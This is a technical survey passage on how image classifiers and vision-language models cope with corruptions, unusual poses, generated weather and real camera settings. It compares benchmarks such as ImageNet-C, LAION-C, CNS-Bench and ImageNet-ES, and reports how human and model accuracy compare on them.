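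A second measure, the relative corruption error, counts only the errors that the corruption adds. Without fog, AlexNet's errors would total 5 × 43.5 = 217.5 points, so fog adds 132.5. For the newer network, fog adds 260 − 119.5 = 140.5 points, which gives a relative corruption error of 140.5 / 132.5 = 106%. The newer network is still more accurate in fog than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy slightly more.

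The average score gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, but no real road or harbour has them in equal proportions. ResNet-50's corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, so the score for a single condition is more useful than the average to a buyer who cares about that condition.

### From ResNet-50 to DINOv3

The 2019 results show how much the choice of measure matters.

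| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, because better accuracy on clean images explained most of the gain on corrupted ones. The results in the lower rows are more encouraging. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy was again an unreliable guide to accuracy on corrupted images.

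VGG-19, one of the 2016 networks, also appears in the 2019 results. It makes 63% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but 97% as many under elastic stretching, so its advantage almost disappears. Part of this narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since the ratio approaches 100% when images are so damaged that both networks fail. The 2019 results are still better evidence that VGG-19 was fragile than its 2016 score of 0.68, because they include a clean baseline.

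A companion set, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, classified neighbouring frames differently 15.6% of the time.

Scores have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network from Meta trained on unlabeled images. With a simple classifier on top, it scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against ResNet-50's 76.7. Its error on clean images is 11.6%, about half of ResNet-50's, so performance improved more on corrupted images than on clean ones. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations differ in image size and other details.

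Strong models still differ a good deal on corrupted photographs. In the same comparison, SigLIP 2, a model trained on images with text, is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs (89.1% against 88.4%) but does worse on ImageNet-C, with a score of 30.0. Training on web images doesn't guarantee a good score. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with captions, averages only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% under brightness changes and 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

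Some errors at severity 5, the highest level, may be unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out because the damage often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich didn't test people on the images, so they couldn't say how many remain recognisable, but DINOv3's low error score suggests that most do.

Small models also still have trouble with two successor sets. ImageNet-C̄ has ten other corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC has twelve, many of which depend on the scene's depth. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small networks, sped up by processing fewer pieces of each image, correctly classify about half of the ImageNet-C̄ images and just over 40% of the ImageNet-3DCC images at the highest severity.

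### When corruptions become familiar

ImageNet-C was designed to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discouraged training on the 15 corruptions and supplied four others for tuning. This worked while most classifiers were trained on ImageNet alone.

Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this has undermined ImageNet-C as a test. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A high score may therefore mean only that a model's training data included similar corruptions.

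If a classifier was trained on blurred images, its success on a blur test still tells a buyer that it works on blurred images. But success on corruptions it was trained on is poor evidence of how it will cope with a condition nobody anticipated.

To test unfamiliar conditions, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- *Mosaic* replaces each small tile of the picture with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
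- *Glitched* shifts blocks of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- *Stickers* scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

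The researchers applied each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, producing 131,040 test images. To make the task manageable for people, they grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair". Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

Besides the search, Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that these distortions are less familiar to models. Models do worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, based on features from a CLIP-trained network, LAION-C is also further from LAION's images, at about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. But both results could instead be due to how badly the distortions damage the images. The stickers, for example, hide 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest, which would make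 recognition hard however many such pictures a model had seen.

A more direct test would train two copies of a model, one on ordinary web images and one on the same images with the blurred and noisy ones removed. If familiarity explains the high scores, the second copy should do much worse on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues didn't run this experiment. Their argument that familiarity contributes is plausible, but how much it contributes is unknown.

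### People and models on the same images

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. They recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 each classified 600 images, for 11,400 trials in total. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for high accuracy.

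| Accuracy | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |

The best model beats the best person on four distortions, nearly ties on one and trails on mosaics. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each, so an individual's score has a margin of error of roughly five or six points, which is larger than the gaps in the first three rows. On shapes, stickers and the checkerboard, the models lead by 18 to 41 points.

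This reverses a 2018 result, in which Geirhos and another group of colleagues found people far better than neural networks at classifying distorted images. In 2021 they reported from a larger comparison that the gap was closing. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), that comparison used 17 sets of altered images and 85,120 trials by 90 people. By 2025 the gap had closed on these distortions, though people might still do better on other changes, such as unusual poses.

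The comparison favours the models in some respects. The "best model" comes from a larger pool than the "best person", since only about six people saw each distortion. The time limit may also have lowered the participants' scores. But pool size can't explain the whole result, because a single model, EVA-G, averages 67.5% over all six distortions, while the best people average 55.2%.

Ordinary classifiers remain far behind people. ResNet-50, trained with an improved recipe, averages 19.9%, while the average person scores 47.0%. Web-scale training alone doesn't close the gap, since a mid-sized model trained on LAION's two-billion-image collection averages 36.4%. A buyer therefore can't infer from the best models' results that the one on offer performs as well as a person.

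Li and colleagues suggest that masked image modelling may explain the strong results on hidden objects. In this kind of training, a model learns to fill in missing parts of pictures, which resembles recognising an object behind stickers. EVA-G learned this way. But masked training alone doesn't account for the results, because BEiT-v2 also learned this way, and its large version gets 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, not far above guessing.

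### Different errors from people's

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and models fail on the same images. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures how far their errors coincide:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong, and κ compares how often they agree with what chance would predict. Suppose a person is right on 60% of images and a model on 70%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 42% of images and both wrong on 12%, so they would agree on 54%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ = (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.35. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

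On LAION-C, κ between people and models ranges from about 0 to 0.4. Their errors overlap somewhat more than expected by chance, but on many images only one of them is wrong. The range is similar to the one from 2021, although models have become much more accurate since. Li and colleagues conclude that models have improved without becoming more like people.

That conclusion requires knowing how often two people fail on the same LAION-C images, but nobody can calculate this because only one person classified each distorted image in the human experiment. If people differ widely from one another, a κ of 0.4 between a person and a model would be less remarkable.

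Another sign that models work differently is that some can still name an object when stickers cover nearly all of it. Li and colleagues believe these models use the bits of background still visible. Background cues fail when an object appears in an unusual setting, such as a cow on a beach.

Because the overlap is low, an operator can't tell which images will defeat a classifier by judging which ones look difficult. But a person who checks the classifier's answers will catch more of its errors than if both tended to fail on the same images.

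### Whether the distorted images can be solved

If every model fails a test, the images may be unreadable. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large web-trained model on more than 336,000 photographs with the LAION-C distortions. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so none were in the test.

Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Most of the distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the object.

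The evidence is weaker for shapes and stickers because the paper's two tables give different accuracies before the extra training. The summary table gives 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers, while the figures by intensity average about 12% and 45%. Both tables show large gains after the training. At the highest intensity, however, the retrained model gets only 14.3% of sticker images right, so many of those images may be impossible to classify.

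The retrained model's scores are a lower bound on what a model could achieve on these images, since a better model could score higher. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for any normal model, but one of the other 57 models scored 98.6% on the checkerboard, above the retrained model's 97.8%.

The experiment is also relevant to the 2016 call for more effort. Training on a known distortion works very well against that distortion, but this result doesn't show that the model would handle a seventh distortion any better.

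### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take images and text together, so testers often score their answers to questions rather than their choices from a fixed list of labels. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 133 test settings comprised 42 kinds of alteration at three strengths each, plus seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down.

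Their main results cover nine of the models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, the set that depends more on the picture, these models average 88% accuracy with clean images. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the 42 mild alterations lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, but a few others are surprisingly harmful.

| Alteration | Loss of accuracy on MMBench |
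|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 points on average |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 points on average |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points on average |
| Picture upside down | 10.3 points on average |
| Strong upsampling | up to 34 points |

Upsampling enlarges an image by computing new pixels between the existing ones. Saxena and colleagues suspect the damage occurs because these models cut an image into small square patches. Glass blur and upsampling disturb the pattern within each patch, while darkening leaves it intact. If they are right, how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to the risk.

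Mild glass blur hurts performance more than strong glass blur on both question sets. The models may really behave this way, but the settings behind the labels "mild" and "strong" are worth checking. There are no human scores for the altered images, so it is unclear how much detail people could still make out after the strongest upsampling.

The weakness to upsampling is partly good news for an operator because, unlike fog, resizing in their own software is something engineers can control and test before deployment.

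A drop in question-answering accuracy also differs from a drop in classification accuracy, because models can answer some questions from the text alone. Without pictures, the nine models still average about 41% on MMBench, because the wording of the questions and answer options gives clues. On MMMU-Pro, the second set, which has professional-level questions, pictures add only 11.9 points on average. A model can therefore look robust on that set because it hardly uses the pictures.

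*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of score. For classification, the testers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features. For question answering, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about the same subjects. These are the losses under the strongest blur:

| Model and subject | Classification | Multiple choice |
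|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds | 15.2 points | 9.8 points |
| InternVL3, birds | 29.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, aircraft | 7.0 points | 14.0 points |
| InternVL3, aircraft | 10.4 points | 10.0 points |

For birds, both models look more robust on the questions than on classification, but for aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL looks less robust on the questions. No fixed correction can convert one score into the other, so a buyer who needs a classifier has to test classification.

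Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. Saxena and colleagues also report a mean corruption error, but they divide by the errors of Gemma-3-12B, one of the models they tested, instead of AlexNet's, so their best result on MMBench, 62.9%, can't be compared with the ImageNet-C scores.

### Newer and larger models

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared six models that reason at length before answering with the models they were built from. When images were corrupted, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on an average of 91% of the questions they had both answered correctly with clean images. Robustness to corruption therefore seems to depend mainly on the underlying model rather than on the added reasoning.

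Sun and colleagues also added meaningful but irrelevant content to 506 images without hiding the evidence for the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, and one reasoning model's fell by 12.8 points. The images remained clear, so a corruption test would not have revealed this weakness.

Several 2026 tests include large commercial models. One of them, *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used 273 questions that combine text, sound and pictures or video. Heavy visual noise lowered the scores of the six Gemini versions by between 8.9 and 15.6 points, while blur, low resolution and brightness changes lowered them by less than 4. The main results count only altered pictures that people had checked and found interpretable, so unreadable images are unlikely to explain the losses from noise.

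Milder noise does less harm. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) added three levels of grain to computer-drawn scenes and asked ten commercially hosted models about geometry and physics. At the strongest level, Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1 points, the largest drop, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1. Some of the weaker models' scores had little room to fall, because always giving the most common answer would have scored almost as well.

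*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tests GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro under a wider range of noise. Noise with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the brightness scale made no clear difference to accuracy. When the standard deviation equalled the whole scale, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 41.3%.

These results suggest that large recent models tolerate light noise but lose accuracy under heavy noise. All three tests had models answer questions, so they do not measure classification accuracy. None includes GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026. A more capable model does not necessarily handle noise better. In the grain test, the two most accurate models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lost 0.1 points, and Claude Opus 5, which lost more than any other model.

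## Tests on rendered and generated scenes

Software can add fog to a photograph of a truck, but it can't turn the truck around, because the photograph doesn't show the truck's other side. A three-dimensional model includes that side, and a program called a renderer can calculate how the model would look in a photograph, given a background, a set of lights and a camera position. A tester can change one of these inputs and keep the others fixed to measure the effect of viewpoint, size or lighting alone.

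*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered 30 objects that a driver might see, such as school buses and traffic lights. Six numbers set each object's pose, three for its position and three for its rotation. Google's Inception-v3 network classified 83% of ordinary views correctly, but its accuracy on random poses was only 3% for the median object.

That 3% depends heavily on the nuisance distribution. Every rotation was equally likely, so most of the buses were tilted or upside down. Many were also far from the camera, where people might struggle to recognize them too. The result shows how much the network relied on familiar views, but not how often it would fail on a road.

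### Five nuisances compared

*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of several nuisances on the same objects, using more than 7 million rendered images of 2,700 objects from 54 classes. Each object had a standard pose, position, size, lighting colour and background. The researchers varied these factors singly, in pairs and all together. When varied alone, each factor took 101 evenly spaced values, except the background, which had 25 versions. The combinations used a coarser grid of 11 values and 10 backgrounds.

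The researchers tested 11 networks that were among the best of their time, including CLIP. They adapted the networks to the 54 classes either by training a simple classifier on top of the unchanged network or by fine-tuning the network (adjusting all its weights). The training images showed objects only in their standard settings, and the test used objects the networks had not seen. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the standard settings averaged 82.7%. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one factor varied.

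| Factor varied | Average loss after fine-tuning | Range across the 11 networks | Average loss without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 46.4 to 56.4 | 42.0 |
| Background | 22.1 | 9.8 to 44.7 | 26.2 |
| Size | 20.2 | 16.5 to 24.7 | 22.7 |
| Position | 6.4 | 2.8 to 17.7 | 5.8 |
| Lighting colour | 3.2 | 0.2 to 14.6 | 2.1 |

Pose was a serious problem for every network, but sensitivity to the background varied widely. MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, had the largest loss for every factor except pose. Similar training may have helped EVA-G recognise objects behind stickers, so a network trained with a method that helps with one nuisance can still be weak against another.

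Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the order of the factors reflects how engineers alter training photographs. Engineers routinely shift the photographs or change their colours, which imitates changes in position and lighting colour well, but no simple operation on pixels can show an object from behind or change its size against a fixed background. This is a hypothesis, and the ranges over which the factors were varied may also explain part of the pattern. Turning a chair upside down and moving it to the edge of the picture can't be measured in the same unit, so the ranges can't be matched across factors. A narrower range of rotations would have produced a smaller loss for pose.

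The researchers also conclude that fine-tuning improves accuracy on standard images at the expense of robustness, but their figures only weakly support this. The average loss over all five nuisances was 20.4 points with fine-tuning and 19.8 without it, and MAE accounts for the difference. Without fine-tuning, MAE got only 21% of the standard images right, so it had little accuracy to lose. Excluding MAE, the average loss was 19.4 points with fine-tuning and 21.0 without. The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate, on average, under each of the five nuisances.

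*PUG* (2023) applied the same one-factor design to more realistic scenes from a video-game engine. The models with the highest ImageNet accuracy were not always the most robust on these scenes.

### Training on varied examples

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether networks become more robust when the training images vary too. They raised the share of varied images of each object from 5% to 95%. Robustness improved for every factor, but the gaps came close to closing only when at least half of the images varied. Even at 50%, large gaps remained for pose and size.

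Varying only some of the objects was less effective and sometimes harmful. When 5% of the objects appeared in different positions during training, the loss from changes in position rose from about 5 points to nearly 40, then fell as more objects varied.

In the hardest version, the networks saw variation in only 27 of the 54 classes. For the other classes, the gap averaged 50 points across the five factors, and it was 50 points even for lighting colour, which had been almost harmless. A likely reason is that the variation itself became a cue, though the experiment doesn't isolate this. If trucks are the only objects that appear in red light, a network can learn that red light means "truck" and then misclassify a chair in red light. This is the same kind of shortcut as learning to tell stars from moons by their position.

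Classifiers did better on classes very similar to the varied ones and worst on the most dissimilar classes. Ibrahim and colleagues judged similarity by how closely the class names are related in meaning, which is only a rough guide to whether the objects look alike. Alcorn and colleagues had earlier found that adding misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the training images didn't help much even with other objects of the same kinds. An engineer who adds pictures of overturned trucks to a training set therefore can't assume that the classifier will recognise an overturned forklift, or even a different model of truck.

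### Rendered poses and filmed objects

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested more networks on fewer objects. They rendered 27,540 images of 17 objects, choosing objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when they were nearly upright. In unusual poses, the 38 networks lost between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points of accuracy, and 29.5 on average. The most robust was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images. All the networks did worst on objects turned by 90 degrees.

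Ibrahim and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that altering training pictures helps most with the kind of change the alterations imitate. Noisy Student allows a partial check because its training included rotated pictures, and its results matched the prediction. The network performed very well when a whole picture was rotated. It did less well when only the object was rotated against an upright background, and it also had difficulty with objects turned in depth to show a different side.

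Real scenes often combine nuisances. When Abbas and Deny both rotated and shrank the objects, a simple rule predicted the accuracy of most networks:

accuracy under both changes = accuracy under rotation × accuracy under shrinking

If a network is right on 90% of rotated objects and 80% of shrunken ones, multiplying the two accuracies predicts 72% for objects that are both. The best network Abbas and Deny tested scored 75% on the combination. If the multiplication rule also held for five nuisances that each left accuracy at 90%, the combined accuracy would be only 59%, but Abbas and Deny didn't test that many. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that newer models also have more difficulty when changes combine. In its hardest test with flat shapes, every model matched fewer than 80% of the shapes correctly, while people matched nearly all of them.

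Abbas and Deny also used about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking round everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that mostly show objects from their usual side. Four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both sets. The CO3D videos show objects from behind, but rarely from below or upside down. The loss on CO3D is therefore probably a better guide than the loss on rendered poses for a camera at a factory gate, where trucks are upright, but the rendered poses are more relevant for a drone searching through wreckage.

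### People and models on rotated objects

Some rendered views may be hard for anyone to recognise, so Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. The test had 147 images of 51 objects without backgrounds. The objects were upright in 51 images and rotated in 96. For each image, participants chose between the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing would be right half the time.

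Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern followed each image to interrupt further processing. All participants later repeated the test without a time limit and took two seconds per image on average. The researchers compared the participants with vision-language models and with five "pure vision" networks, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

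| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SWAG, the best pure vision network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of the five pure vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

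SWAG's 70.1% is only about what a viewer would score by recognising 40% of the objects and guessing the rest, with half the guesses correct. People with enough time had no such trouble recognising the objects, although the best models had matched or beaten them on digitally distorted images.

The choice of images made the test harder for networks. The researchers ran 180 random rotations of each object through Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, then picked one that it got right and, where they could find one, another that it got wrong. As a result, 45 of the 96 rotated images (47%) were known failures of this network, although the researchers report that it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. Other networks tend to fail on the same images. The five pure vision networks averaged 80.0% on the images that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting these two scores by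 EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses gives an average of about 76%, rather than 67%.

The wrong answer choices also came from EfficientNet and were usually its mistaken answer or its second choice. They probably misled similar networks more often than random wrong labels would have, and reweighting can't correct for that. But the selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because even on the images that EfficientNet got right, SWAG scored 82% and people nearly 100%.

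When people saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they recognised rotated objects about as well as the pure vision networks did. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people need more time to gather evidence or pass signals back and forth between brain areas. The pure vision networks process each image in a single pass, so a longer look can't help them. Even at 40 milliseconds, people made different errors from the networks. Every network mistook a folded stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, but people usually recognised it. Some people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which the networks did not.

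Gemini's result shows that a model can match people on this test, but the reason is uncertain. The objects came from a public website, so Gemini may have seen them in training, as Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge. Its developers may also have trained it on more pictures of rotated objects. Repeating the test with new, unpublished objects would help separate these explanations.

### Newer models and rotation

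Most tests of newer models measure how well they perceive the rotation itself. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models on pairs of views. When an object had turned, the models detected it 87.8% of the time. When they had to judge whether it had turned by more or less than 90 degrees, their accuracy fell to 37.9%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%.

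The result also depends on the type of picture. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one picture was a rotated copy of another. With letters in Times New Roman, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Models did well on photographs but much worse on sketches, which suggests that they match objects they can name rather than compare shapes. They also have trouble judging how far a photograph has been turned. When *RotBench* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on this, both models were right at all three rotations for only five of 50 photographs.

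A model can misjudge the angle of an overturned truck and still name it correctly, so these errors are not classification failures. Ignoring the angle is even desirable in a classifier, where pose is a nuisance. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that the middle layers of several networks, including DINOv3, carry more usable information about rotation than the final layers. However, a robot that has to pick up a tool by its handle needs to know the angle.

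*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tests an ability closer to recognition. More than 300 people and several models had to pick out the object that didn't match from pictures showing different viewpoints. VGGT, a network trained on multiple views of the same scenes, did about as well as people, with a normalised score of 83.0% against 78.9%. DINOv2-Large, the single-image network that VGGT uses to process each picture, scored only 28.5%. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from learning from separate pictures. More photographs of the usual kind may not fix it, because existing collections strongly favour the viewpoints that photographers normally choose (*Every9D-22M*, 2026).

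None of these newer tests requires a model to name a rotated object, so they don't show whether Gemini's success extends to other recent models.

### Weather of increasing strength

Renderers are less useful for weather, because realistic snow or rain is hard to model and each class of object needs its own three-dimensional model. CNS-Bench, by Dünkel and colleagues, instead uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. For each class and type of change, the researchers trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which shifts the generator's weights:

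new weights = original weights + *s* × adapter

When the number *s* is 0, the generator produces an ordinary picture of, say, a truck. Higher values add more snow. The adapter is inactive for the first quarter of the steps, when the generator sets the layout, so the truck keeps roughly the same shape and position as *s* increases.

The resulting test set contains 192,168 images from 100 ImageNet classes. It covers six weather conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms) and eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. Each condition and style appears at five strengths, alongside images without the change.

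With a slider, a tester can find the point at which a classifier first goes wrong:

failure point = the smallest *s* at which the classifier gives the wrong label

Ranking classifiers by the level at which they first fail can give a different order from ranking them by average accuracy. Suppose classifier A recognises a truck at snow levels 1 to 3 but not at 4 or 5, while classifier B fails only at level 2. B has the higher average accuracy, but A first fails at a higher snow level. An operator who wants to switch to manual checks when snow gets heavy would find A easier to manage, because its errors begin at a predictable level.

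Dünkel and colleagues collected the failure points of many images into a distribution for each model. The number of failures rose gradually under snow, but in cartoon style many failures came suddenly at about *s* = 1.5. This may be partly because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet label, in which case some of these errors are debatable.

The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers. Some rankings changed with severity, so the model with the best average score might not be the best choice for a given condition. For painting style, for example, an early vision transformer called ViT beat the other models at low severity but did worse at high severity.

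The VMamba model had an average relative corruption error of 0.574 across all the changes (lower is better, and AlexNet scores 1). DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, scored 0.610, ConvNeXt 0.686, ResNet-152 0.790 and ViT 0.926. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that VMamba's type of network is more robust than transformers, but the training recipe seems to have mattered more than the type of network in this comparison. DeiT3 and ViT share the same basic design, and the gap between their scores is almost nine times as large as the gap between VMamba and DeiT3.

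### Limits of synthetic images

When a generator adds weather to an image, the object can disappear, so failing to identify it is not a classifier error. To remove such images, Dünkel and colleagues combined four automatic checks of whether an image still matched its class. On images that people had labelled, the filter removed 88% of the mismatched images and 12% of the correct ones. When people later checked images from the final set, about 1% did not show the right class.

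Generators also make unintended changes. If most snowy photographs of trucks in the generator's training data show mountain roads, the snow slider may add mountains too. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended change.

They also compared generated weather with OOD-CV's real photographs of rain, snow and fog. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary OOD-CV images stayed around 95% accurate on generated weather up to *s* = 1.5. Its accuracy fell from *s* = 2, most of all in fog, but stayed higher than on the real photographs. The researchers attribute the difference to noise, image size and other nuisances in the real photographs. The generated weather may also be easier than real weather. Either way, a score on generated fog is likely to overstate accuracy in a real harbour. The slider has no physical unit, so an operator can't convert a failure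 point into metres of visibility.

Some evidence suggests that the artificial look of rendered objects is not the main problem. In Ollikka and colleagues' study, the five pure vision networks recognised between 91% and 100% of rendered objects turned by no more than 10 degrees. If the rendering had confused them, they should have failed on these too. But researchers often select objects that classifiers recognise easily when upright. Alcorn and colleagues kept the best 30 of about 100 object models, partly on this basis. This selection makes it easier to attribute a failure to the pose, but it also makes the upright scores weak evidence of how well a network recognises objects in general.

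### Real cameras under controlled light

Another approach is to take real photographs in a room where the tester controls the light. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a dataset called ImageNet-ES by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographing them 202,000 times. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied three camera settings (sensitivity to light, or ISO; shutter speed; and the size of the lens opening).

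| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Models trained on very large datasets lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50. The small EfficientNet-B0 with the best camera setting did better than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, though the researchers identified that setting afterwards from the results. Improving the photograph can therefore help as much as choosing a larger model.

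The average over manual settings gives extreme settings as much weight as ordinary ones, and some of the photographs are too dark or too bright to show the object. According to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), ISO values in ImageNet-ES's validation images range from 200 to 12,800, compared with 50 to 3,200 in a collection of ordinary Flickr photographs.

Better scores on digital corruptions don't always carry over to changes in a real camera. When Baek and colleagues added two strong forms of digital alteration to ResNet-50's fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, which uses digital corruptions, but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES, which uses real camera changes. A published ResNet-50 trained with the same alterations did much better on ImageNet-ES than the plain version, but it had also learned from more images, so the cause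 of its advantage is unclear.

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) made ImageNet-ES Diverse by photographing printed pictures under six lighting conditions. They used prints because a screen, unlike most objects, gives off its own light. They used the dataset to test Lens, a method that takes several photographs with different camera settings and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. Lens clearly outperformed automatic exposure.

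A later study casts doubt on how much of the difficulty came from light and camera settings. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the same pictures at two sizes and photographed them at different zoom levels. They also photographed four real objects, all scale models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the same 12 model versions.

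| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-ES Diverse photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small prints, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Larger prints, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Larger prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Four real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% |

The new sets of prints used the same pictures, lamp and camera, but accuracy under automatic exposure ranged from 54% to 88% depending only on print size and zoom. Much of the measured difficulty can therefore come from small, blurry prints instead of the nuisances under test. Yuan and colleagues couldn't identify why the original photographs were even harder to classify. The camera may have set its exposure for the white area around each print, leaving the picture too dark.

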